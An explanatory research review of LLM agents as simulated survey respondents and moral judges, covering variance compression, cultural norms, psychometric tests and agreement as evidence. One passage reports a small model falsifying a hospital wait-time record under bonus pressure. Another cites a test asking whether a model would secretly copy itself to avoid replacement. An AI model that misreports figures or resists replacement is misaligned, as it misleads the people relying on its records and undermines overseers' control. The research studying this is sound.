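Agents disagree with each other less than people do, which also helps to explain why simulated experiments exaggerate effects. Measures such as Cohen's d divide the difference between group means by the standard deviation within groups. A difference of half a point is therefore an effect of 0.25 if the standard deviation is 2, but an effect of 1 if agents' answers have a standard deviation of 0.5. The smaller spread also makes a trivial difference more likely to reach statistical significance.

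The Pew Research Center study *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) also found that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some opinions look nearly universal. Even agents modelled on particular people, known as "digital twins", do not yet reproduce those people's views, according to *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026).

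Agents' answers can carry some information about human disagreement even when they vary too little. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026), six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, predicted the life satisfaction of 93,901 people from their survey profiles. Within income groups, the spread of the predictions was 24% to 60% smaller than in the human data. But all six models' predictions, like the human data, varied relatively more among the poorest people than among those with middle incomes. A researcher could therefore have learned which groups vary most, though not by how much. However, life satisfaction is not a normative judgement, and comparing variation between groups cannot work for items such as bribery in the Singapore simulation, where all the agents within each group gave the same answer.

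### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Agents might still be useful if they could show how norms differ between societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* tested whether they can, using the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios. The scenarios placed 15 behaviours, such as kissing, talking and reading a newspaper, in ten situations. Four models estimated each society's average rating on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

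The models could be wrong about how much societies differ or about which ones are more permissive. If three societies have averages of −1, 0 and 1, estimates of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 and estimates of 0.5, −0.5 and 0 both have half the true spread, but only the first set has the societies in the right order. The table gives the spread of the estimates as a share of the spread in the survey (k), the correlation between the estimates and the survey averages across societies (r), and the average error in the level. All three are averaged over the scenarios.

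| Model | Spread (k) | Correlation (r) | Average error in level | Squared error compared with assuming no differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | −0.32 | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | −0.64 | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | −0.19 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | −0.44 | 91% |

The last column is a new calculation for a scenario with average values of k and r. It leaves out the error in the level and compares the model's estimates with a guess that every society has the same norm. The ratio of the squared errors is

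1 + k² − 2kr

For Gemini, this ratio is 1 + 0.22 − 0.31, or 0.91. The models' estimates of cultural differences were therefore little or no better than assuming there were none. Doubling Gemini's estimates to restore the missing spread would raise the ratio to 1.26, because it would also double the errors in the pattern. Some of the mismatch comes from sampling noise in the survey, but correcting for it raised the correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

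The models were most accurate on kissing and flirting, and generally on behaviour that people object to as vulgar, perhaps because people write more openly about differences in how it is judged. They did poorly on ordinary behaviour such as talking.

Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, so comparing them separates the effect of country from that of language. None of the four models reproduced the difference between the two societies' answers, whether prompted in English or Arabic. Vicario and colleagues also found that GPT-4o-mini's answers in different languages showed smaller national differences than people's answers did.

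A model's default ratings can resemble its own estimates of American norms and still describe the actual norms poorly. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth model's ratings were second closest to its US estimates. Americans' actual answers, however, ranked only between fourth and 24th closest among the 90 societies.

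Accuracy also varies between populations. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, compared simulated and real survey answers in 59 countries and found that they matched better in wealthier and more technologically advanced ones. Researchers would save the most by using agents where surveys are scarce, but agents may be least accurate there.

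### Measurement invariance

Researchers use questionnaires to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as support for equality, by asking respondents to rate statements. Comparing two groups is valid only if the same level of support leads to the same ratings in both, a condition psychologists call measurement invariance.

Suppose people rate a statement at 1 + 0.5 × their support for equality, while agents rate it at 2 + 0.25 × the support of the people they represent.

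| Support for equality | People's rating | Agents' rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 4 |

In a country where support averages 4, both groups have an average rating of 3, and the agents look like good substitutes. In a more egalitarian country, the agents' average rating would be a full point too low. The groups match in the first country only because the lines relating each group's average rating to support happen to cross there.

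Different comparisons require different degrees of invariance. To study how support for equality relates to something else, such as income, researchers need the slopes (0.5 and 0.25 in the example) to be the same for people and agents. To compare average scores, they also need the starting points (1 and 2) to be the same. They can test this by fitting one statistical model to both groups, first with separate slopes and starting points and then with shared ones. If the shared version fits clearly worse, the questionnaire works differently for people and agents. Researchers cannot run this test on an item that every agent answers identically, because they need variation in the answers to estimate a slope.

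*Plausible but Not Valid* ran related checks on 37 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Agents given the profiles of 100 real Lithuanian employees answered 68 questions about their work. A combined score from 0 to 1 measured how closely the answers resembled those of the full human sample in distribution, correlations and other statistical properties. The employees' own answers scored 0.89, and the best model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.81. A simple statistical generator that used other employees' answers and no language model scored 0.82.

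The agents tended to merge related concepts that people distinguished. By a standard test, 67% of the pairs of subscales were too similar to count as separate in the agents' answers, compared with 33% in people's. The agents' data also showed significant indirect effects on four of seven paths where people's data showed none. An equation fitted to the agents' answers predicted real employees' answers worse than guessing the average would have.

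These questions were not about morality, but a moral questionnaire that distinguishes equality from proportionality could fail in the same way. If agents treated both as general fairness, a researcher might find a strong correlation between the two that does not exist in people.

Averaging all the models' answers gave a score of 0.56, lower than any single model's, because it removed the differences between respondents. Adding models makes an estimate of the agents' average more precise, as the calculation of effective sample size showed, but it doesn't make the agents more like a population of people.

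### When the averages match

A match between agents and people is weak evidence if a different model or language would have given a different average answer. In the income experiment by Deck and colleagues, for example, agents running on one set of US models came close to the students' support for the average with a floor, but agents running on the Chinese models or Gemini did not.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how weak such evidence can be. Suppose people's average on some item is 5.5, and agents' averages fall anywhere between 4 and 7 with equal probability, depending on the model and language but not on what people think. The chance that one set-up lands within 0.3 of the human average is 0.6 / 3, or 20%. If a researcher tries 12 independent set-ups, the chance that at least one lands that close is

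1 − 0.8¹² = 93%

If agents that track human opinion always matched it, a match in one set-up chosen beforehand would be five times as likely from them as from agents that don't track it, which match 20% of the time (1 / 0.2). But agents that don't track it would match in at least one of 12 set-ups 93% of the time. A match in the best of 12 would therefore be only 1.07 times as likely from agents that do (1 / 0.93), which makes it very weak evidence of tracking.

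People's answers also change with the wording and language of a question. But a survey of people estimates the answers a particular population would give to that questionnaire, and a larger random sample brings the estimate closer to those answers. Adding more agents only brings the estimate closer to the model's own average. Because a single match between agents and people may be luck, stronger evidence would come from choosing one set-up in advance and testing it on many items for which people's average answers differ widely. If the agents' averages rise and fall with people's across those items, the agents must contain some information about people.

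Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, asks whether polls are measurements or forecasts. A measurement has to be of something that exists, while a forecast only has to predict an outcome and can be made without talking to people. On this view, an agent survey is best understood as a forecast of what a human survey would find, so researchers need human answers to know how far to trust it.

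### Personas built from people's values

One possible fix is to base agents' personas on people's values instead of their age, job or nationality. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) does this using real respondents to the World Values Survey. The researchers turned each respondent's answers on topics such as religion, authority and family into short descriptions. A model then answered other survey questions as each respondent, and the researchers averaged its answers for each country.

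One study tested models from the GPT-5.4, Gemini 3, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Ministral 3 families on ten countries. Personas based on values usually gave a smaller error than naming the country or describing people's demographics. The largest improvements were for countries that probably appear less in training data, such as Ghana. Adding nationality to the value-based personas made little further difference, which suggests that the values already provided most of the information the country label would have added.

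The answers still varied too little, so Abels and colleagues added a second step. Raising the temperature spreads answers out but also tends to pull their average towards the middle of the scale. They therefore adjust the probability pₖ of each rating rₖ to

qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × exp(β × rₖ)

where T sets the spread and β shifts the answers up or down until the average returns to its original value. The symbol ∝ means that the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. The following example uses invented probabilities, with T = 2 and β = 0.25.

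| Rating | Original | Higher temperature only | With the average restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 4% | 10.9% | 7.0% |
| 3 | 15% | 21.0% | 17.6% |
| 4 | 70% | 45.5% | 48.9% |
| 5 | 10% | 17.2% | 23.8% |
| Average | 3.84 | 3.58 | 3.84 |
| Variance | 0.47 | 1.13 | 0.91 |

The researchers left out one question, chose T by comparing the model's answers with people's on all the others, and then applied that T to the omitted question. This brought the spread of the model's answers much closer to the spread of people's answers.

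But the method does not correct errors in the average, so it cannot restore disagreement about serious wrongs. On a scale from 1 to 10, answers with an average of m can have a variance of at most (m − 1) × (10 − m). If agents average 1.001 on benefit fraud, their standard deviation cannot exceed 0.095 at any temperature, whereas the standard deviation among Singaporeans was 2.20.

Value-based personas also require a survey of the population's values before the simulation. The personas can extend that survey to new questions, which could save money, but they can't replace it. Abels and colleagues warn that accurate averages do not imply accurate predictions for individuals. They also note that they tested the method only on the World Values Survey.

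### Adding agents to a human sample

A safer design uses agents to add information to a human survey. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, studied several ways to do this, including prediction-powered estimation. A researcher surveys a small random sample of n people and has an agent predict each person's answer from a profile. Agents also predict the answers of a much larger number of people, N, from the same population, whose profiles are available but who have not answered the question. The corrected average is

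agents' average for the N profiles + (people's average for the n − agents' average for the n)

Suppose 200 people give an average rating of 4.3, while the agents for those people average 5.1, which is 0.8 too high. If the agents for another 10,000 profiles average 5.0, the formula subtracts the same 0.8 to give a corrected estimate of 4.2.

This works even with a badly biased model. If the agents' ratings were all two points higher, both of their averages would rise by two and the estimate would stay at 4.2. The bias can also vary from person to person because, in a random sample, the average error for the 200 people is an unbiased estimate of the average error in the whole population.

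What the model's quality determines is how much the agents add. The researcher can give the agents' information more or less weight, depending on how well it predicts real answers. With the best weight and a very large N, n people are worth

n / (1 − ρ²)

people in an ordinary survey, where ρ is the correlation between people's answers and their agents' predictions. With 200 people, a correlation of 0.3 gives the precision of 220, a correlation of 0.5 that of 267, and a correlation of 0.8 that of 556. The poor results for digital twins suggest that the gain will often be small. If every agent answers 1, as on bribery in Singapore, the two averages for the agents cancel and the estimate is simply the human average. The agents then add nothing, but they do no harm.

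The correction becomes unreliable in several situations:

- **The samples come from different populations.** If the 200 people are students and the 10,000 profiles are of adults of all ages, the agents' error for students may not apply to the rest.
- **The set-up changes.** The model version, prompt and language must be the same for both sets of profiles, or the measured error belongs to a different set of agents.
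- **The researcher tunes the prompt on the same people.** Adjusting it until the agents match the 200 makes their error look smaller than it is for everyone else. A separate group of people for tuning avoids this.
- **The researcher reuses the correction elsewhere.** An error measured on divorce in one country says little about bribery there or divorce in another country.

Researchers can apply a similar correction to each condition of an experiment. Van Loon and Kanopka also provide software that helps researchers decide how to split a budget between people and predictions.

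### Useful and unsafe uses

Researchers can reasonably use agents to pilot a study, because people will answer the final version. The pilot may reveal an ambiguous question or a missing answer option before the researchers pay any participants. Agents are less suitable for deciding how many people to recruit. In the first version of the study by Cui and colleagues, the effects found with GPT-4 were on average 1.43 times as large as those in the original studies. The required sample is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who relied on an estimate inflated by that much would recruit only about half as many people as necessary.

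Agents can also help find items on which people disagree. Across the 19 ethical items in the Singapore study, the agents' standard deviations correlate with people's at 0.85 (a new calculation from the published figures). The agents varied most on homosexuality and sex before marriage, which also divided Singaporeans. But agreement among agents is not evidence that people agree. The agents were unanimous about benefit fraud and nearly so about the death penalty, on which people differed widely.

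Agents' forecasts are useful when someone checks them against people's responses. A charity with 50 possible messages about tax cheating could use agents to choose the ten most promising, then test those ten on people. If the forecasts are wrong, the charity may miss a good message, but it won't adopt a bad one based on the forecasts alone.

Agents alone cannot establish how many people accept a serious wrong, because the simulated sample may include no one who accepts it. It is also risky to use them to rank societies by their norms or to describe a population that surveys have rarely reached, since there may be no human answers to reveal errors. Lam and colleagues conclude that simulated samples can help generate hypotheses and test question wording, but should not be used to support claims about what Singaporeans believe.

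## What agent surveys can show about AI norms and about right and wrong

An agent survey that reveals nothing about people can still be useful, because agents now give advice and allocate resources. A company that lets agents decide which customers get a refund needs to know what those agents treat as fair, whether or not people agree. A more ambitious use is to treat the results as evidence about what is right. If agents built on many different models settled on the same principle of justice, that principle might deserve more confidence.

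### Findings about a configuration

The income experiment's results changed with the model and the language, so they do not show that AI in general favours a guaranteed minimum. Each result describes a particular combination of model, persona, language and prompt.

An average over many configurations describes AI agents in general only if the researcher first decides which agents to count. A country's adults form a definite population in which each person counts once, but it is unclear whether a model with a billion users should count as much as one with a thousand. A researcher could define a population, such as the five most popular chatbots in Kenya at their default settings, and draw conclusions about that.

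Even naming the model may not be specific enough when reporting a survey result, because the model's answer can change with how the prompt is framed. *Principled Under Pressure* compares what small open models judge to be right with what they choose when placed in the situation. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital where emergency patients waited 38 minutes on average, and Dana's job depends on a bonus for keeping the figure below 30. OLMo-3 7B recommended recording the true figure when the prompt asked which option Dana should choose, but it recorded 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs when the prompt began "You are Dana".

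OLMo-3 acted against its own judgement in about a fifth of the scenarios, more often than when the prompt left out the pressure. Meta's version of Llama 3.1 8B had a similar gap. Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 made by post-training the same base model differently, had no detectable gap. Two models with identical pre-training can therefore differ in whether they act on their judgements. The format may explain part of the gap, because the models could reason before judging but had to choose an action by giving a single letter. Reasoning about the stakes before acting brought the choices of OLMo-3 and Llama closer to their judgements.

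### Whether test scores predict conduct

If a questionnaire predicted how agents behave, a developer could replace long trials with a few dozen questions. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) checked whether three psychological tests predict behaviour by pairing each with a realistic task.

| Test | Example item | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | "Women are too easily offended." | Write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men |
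| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | How much discrimination limits Black people's chances | Recommend neighbourhoods to white and Black people who are moving to a city |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue." | Give advice on 227 moral dilemmas |

In the letters, Jung and colleagues counted stereotyped words, such as "leader" for men and "warm" for women. For housing, they compared the income, employment and similar features of the neighbourhoods that a model recommended to each group. They used GPT-4o to label whether the moral advice upheld the foundation at stake, such as care or authority, and its labels matched those of human checkers 88% of the time.

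They gave the tests to 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, and first checked whether the scores were reliable. When they reworded the items, most models were about as consistent as people who had answered both versions. Reversing the order of the answer options made the models less consistent. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism items, and Llama 3.1 8B to only 28% of the racism items. The scores correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. For example, models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism (a rank correlation of 0.47).

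But the test scores did not predict how the models behaved in the tasks. Across the 16 models that could do the tasks, the correlations between score and behaviour were either weakly positive or negative. Models with low racism scores tended to recommend worse neighbourhoods to Black users by a wider margin. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism, yet its letters for women were full of phrases such as "warm and generous spirit". Jung and colleagues suggest that models learn in training to be cautious when asked bluntly about women or race, and that a request for a letter does not trigger this caution.

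There is better evidence that the tests fail to predict conduct than that they predict its opposite. With 16 models, a rank correlation has to be about 0.5 to be statistically significant. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, had almost no racial gap in its housing advice, and Qwen 2.5 72B had the largest. A very small model that picked neighbourhoods nearly at random would show no gap either, so ability may explain part of the pattern. On the moral dilemmas, the share of advice that upheld fairness ranged only from 59% to 71% across the models, and for some it varied by several percentage points between runs, so it would have been hard to rank them even with a good test.

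Other researchers, using different methods, have also found a weak link between models' questionnaire answers and their choices or advice. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, turned questionnaire statements into requests for advice and gave both to 25 models. All the models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet on dilemmas that divided people, most of the models recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, compared ten models' scores on a values questionnaire with the values behind their choices in everyday dilemmas, and found a correlation of 0.32. The correlation for 47 Americans was 0.41, so people also show a gap between stated values and choices.

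It also matters whether the questions and the task are in the same conversation. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their intentions in a specific task and then gave them the task. They repeated this with many combinations of temperature and system prompt to see whether the settings that raised a stated intention also changed the behaviour.

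| Behaviour | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Going along with others' opinions | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Taking risks in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |

When a model states its intentions and acts in the same conversation, it can match its behaviour to what it has already written. In separate conversations, only two of the eleven models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a positive link overall between stated intentions and behaviour. Giving the models personas made their stated intentions more consistent across conversations but did not restore the link for any of the other nine. An agent survey with 100 personas may therefore find 100 distinct moral outlooks that would make little difference to what the agents do.

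Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, explain why such a gap is likely. A questionnaire might tell a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. A working agent might come across the same news in an email, among others about lunch plans and a fire-safety policy, without being asked what it would do. The agent also has tools instead of two answer options, and its actions change what it sees next. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that how far questionnaire answers carry over to agents' behaviour is still an open empirical question. Until researchers settle it, a company that wants to know how its agents decide refunds should test them on refunds, in the configuration it plans to use.

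### Agreement as evidence

The argument for treating agents' agreement as moral evidence has three steps:

1. Agents agree that a principle is right.
2. Agreement among competent and independent judges is evidence that they are correct.
3. The agents' agreement therefore supports the principle.

How much it supports the principle depends on what "competent" and "independent" amount to. Suppose a moral question has two possible answers that seem equally likely, and five agents all give the same one. If each agent is right with probability p and they judge independently, their agreement multiplies the odds in favour of that answer by

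[p / (1 − p)]⁵

With p = 0.6, this is 1.5⁵, or 7.6. The next table compares this with other cases.

| Five agents that agree | Odds multiplied by | Probability that they are right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each right 60% of the time | 7.6 | 88% |
| All copy one shared answer half the time, otherwise independent (60%) | 1.65 | 62% |
| Always give the same answer (60%) | 1.5 | 60% |
| Independent, each right 50% of the time | 1 | 50% |
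| Independent, each right 40% of the time | 0.13 | 12% |

Copying greatly weakens unanimity as evidence for a principle, because it can easily make agents unanimous whether the answer is right or wrong. If agents copy a shared answer half the time, then when they are unanimous, copying is usually the reason. If the agents are right less often than chance, their agreement is evidence against the principle.

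Competence is hard to measure without known correct answers, but cases on which nearly everyone agrees can substitute for them. Taubenfeld and colleagues had ten people judge each of their 2,262 scenarios. In one, a flash sale for a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes and the user has not checked their savings or work schedule. All ten preferred to wait, while Grok 4 advised booking. In scenarios where at least eight of the ten agreed, some leading models recommended the opposite 15% to 20% of the time, and small models often did little better than chance.

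These figures somewhat understate the models' competence, because some of the apparent consensus is due to chance. Even if the public were evenly split on a scenario, at least eight of ten people would take the same side 11% of the time. Many of the scenarios concern prudence or tact more than morality, and doing well on easy cases would not show competence on hard ones, such as judging how much inequality is just.

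A more serious problem is that the agents' answers are not independent. Agents on the same model share all their training, and different models are not very independent either. Taubenfeld and colleagues took one answer from each of ten models from different families. Even when people were evenly divided between two actions, an average of at least 83% of the models recommended the same one. If the models had chosen at random, the more popular action would have received about 62% of the answers on average.

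Huang and colleagues found even closer agreement between five US and five Chinese models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. They counted how often each model chose actions that expressed each of ten values, such as security or tradition. The correlation between any two models was at least 0.99, whereas for pairs of people it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The contrast is partly due to the method, because each person answered only about 107 questions and most models answered 15,000. Two models can also choose a value equally often without making the same choice in each case. People's averaged choices also correlated with the models' choices at 0.99, so much of the pattern may be due to how appealing the particular options were.

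Models may agree closely because they copy a shared answer, but competent judges who see the same reasons should also agree, so shared mistakes are better evidence of copying. Taubenfeld and colleagues found a possible example in scenarios where several models encouraged people to express their emotions but most human judges favoured keeping composure. If the human judges were right, the models had a common bias, and their agreement on such questions adds little evidence beyond one model's opinion.

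Treating agents' judgements as evidence about justice also risks counting the same evidence twice, because a model learns about justice from what people have written. If its agents favour a guaranteed minimum because many writers do, their agreement repeats those writers' views. The agents would add evidence only if they had found something the writers had missed.

The argument fails at its first step in the income experiment because agents on different models preferred different principles. The 14 groups on Chinese models that chose the highest floor do not confirm Rawls's theory, nor do the Gemini groups refute it.

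### From is to ought

Even perfect agreement would show only what agents judge. Deck and colleagues warn against assuming that a model is ethically adequate if it matches human consensus. They compare this assumption to the naturalistic fallacy, by which they mean deriving what ought to be from what is. The term comes from G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). The same objection applies to agents. The fact that most agents chose a guaranteed minimum does not imply that it is just, any more than the wide acceptance of slavery in the past implies that slavery was just.

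The argument from agreement can avoid this fallacy by treating agreement as a sign of rightness rather than its definition, just as a thermometer's reading is a sign of temperature. But an engineer can check a thermometer in boiling water, whereas any check on a moral judge relies on other moral judgements. The move from "is" to "ought" therefore needs an extra premise, that these particular judges tend to be right, and there is little evidence for that premise when the judges are agents.

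People's agreement can also matter because it is a form of consent, whether or not they are right. Five students who agree on how to share their earnings must live with the result, so their agreement has some authority over them even if a philosopher could show that another principle was better. Agents have no earnings to lose, and nobody has authorised them to consent on anyone's behalf, so their agreement lacks this authority however closely their choices match the students'.

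### The argument from irrelevant factors

A stronger objection to using agents as moral judges is that their answers depend on things with no moral importance. A judgement based on moral reasons should stay the same when those reasons do. If relabelling an answer option changes the verdict, at least one of the two verdicts was based on something other than the moral reasons.

This limits how often a model can be right, even if nobody knows the right answers. Suppose each case has exactly one right verdict. When a model gives different verdicts on two versions of a case, at most one of them is right. If this happens in a share f of cases, the model's average accuracy over the two versions is at most

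1 − f / 2

Changing the labels altered 20% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices in the Moral Machine dilemmas, so its accuracy on them could not exceed 90%. It could be much lower, since the model may also have been wrong in dilemmas where its choice stayed the same.

Labels are one problem, and incidental emotional details are another. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites other researchers' finding that such details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases that were not especially ambiguous.

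Language is a less clear example than labels. A model may treat a story written in Chinese as set in China, and a different judgement may then be reasonable because the facts are different. The objection applies fully only if the prompt specifies the place and the people involved, and the translation preserves the meaning.

### People change their answers too

If inconsistency disqualifies agents, it may disqualify people too. Huang and colleagues showed their 47 participants five scenarios twice, with the four options in a different order the second time. People made the same choice 69.4% of the time. If each scenario had a right answer, the formula above limits their accuracy to 85%. Fatigue probably caused some of the changes, since the questionnaire took about two hours. The figure is not directly comparable with Llama's because the tasks were different.

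People also answer moral dilemmas differently in a foreign language. Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, give the example of a surgeon who could use a comatose patient's organs to save five others, although the patient has a 50% chance of survival. Research over the past decade has found that people are more willing to accept such a sacrifice when they are using a foreign language, a pattern known as the foreign-language effect. Barabadi and colleagues describe three possible causes:

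- **Less emotion:** words learned later in life carry less feeling, so the thought of killing the patient is less repellent.
- **More effort:** reading a foreign language is harder, which may make people think more carefully.
- **Weaker memories:** people store experiences and cultural rules along with the language in which they learned them, so a foreign language brings fewer of these to mind.

Which answer to trust depends on what causes the effect. People's judgement in a foreign language may be better if the language makes them think harder, but worse if it only dulls their aversion to killing. Someone who doubts moral intuitions in general could use the effect as evidence against human judges, too.

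Barabadi and colleagues asked whether models, which are often thought to be unemotional, would judge as people do when using a foreign language. They gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 12 scenarios from earlier studies of Persian speakers. Both models accepted a sacrifice to save more lives in some scenarios and rejected it in others, so they did not simply favour the greater number.

People's moral judgements are also inconsistent, so if some inconsistency were enough to discredit all of a model's judgements, it would discredit all human ones too. This does not show that models are reliable. People also have ways to reduce the effects of their inconsistency. Someone who learns that the order of the options changed their answer can reconsider the case, and a jury brings together people with different habits and experiences. But a bias in a popular model affects every conversation in which the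 same conditions arise, and adding more agents that run on that model does not correct it.

### Keeping only the stable judgements

A defender of agent surveys could set aside the unstable answers and keep those that stay the same when the label, order, language or model changes. Rawls similarly gave weight to judgements that people make calmly and confidently, and discounted those they make when upset or hesitant.

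A stability test would remove some errors, but most of the judgements that remain would be the easy ones. Suppose a model gets 57 of 60 clear cases and 22 of 40 hard cases right, for an overall accuracy of 79%. The test removes 30 of the hard cases and leaves ten, of which the model got six right. Overall accuracy rises to 90% (63 of 70), but accuracy on hard cases rises only from 55% to 60%. The researcher has more reason to trust the model about bribery, which almost everyone already condemns, but little more reason to trust it about which incomes are just.

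Stability can also have causes unrelated to good judgement. A model that condemns everything is perfectly stable, and so is a bias that all developers have trained into their models. When a stable answer conflicts with most people's view, it might still be worth looking for a reason people have missed. That reason would have to persuade people on its merits, however many agents gave it.

### Verdicts or reasoning

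This suggests that researchers should examine models' reasoning as well as their verdicts. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference such as the majority view. Only 33 asked for a justification, and ten considered whether a verdict was reasonable even if it differed from the reference. Snoswell and colleagues object to comparing verdicts with a reference because reasonable people disagree about many moral questions, so there is often no single correct verdict. Nearly all the papers also used cases that pointed out the morally relevant facts, although in real situations noticing those facts is part of the task.

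In 2026, researchers disagreed about how well models do when they are judged on their reasoning. The dispute is about MoReBench, a set of 1,000 dilemmas for which philosophers listed the points that a good analysis should cover. Even leading models missed many of these points. Zhu and Lazar reply that the comparison is unfair, because the philosophers were asked to list every relevant consideration, while the models were asked to write an analysis, which need not mention them all. They therefore asked models to write lists too, for 100 of the dilemmas. The table shows the share of the philosophers' points that each model covered, weighted by importance.

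| Model | In an analysis | In a list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

Zhu and Lazar compared 11 models' lists with the philosophers' lists. Points found only in the models' lists outnumbered points found only in the philosophers' lists by 2.26 to 1. They also found that 44% of the philosophers' lists broke the benchmark's rule that points should be general. Rewriting the lists to follow the rule raised the models' original scores by an average of 18.4 points.

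These results are good evidence that models can identify the considerations that matter, but weaker evidence that they judge well. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, so a model may score well on the list task mainly by listing many familiar considerations. Judging a dilemma also requires deciding which consideration outweighs the others. Zhu and Lazar accept that listing points and organising them into a sound argument are different tasks.

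The optimists and the sceptics may both be right, because a model's output can include every relevant consideration while its verdict still depends on the labels. Researchers could test how the stated reasons relate to the verdict by changing the label or the language and checking whether the two change together. If the verdict reverses while the stated reasons stay the same, those reasons cannot have determined it.
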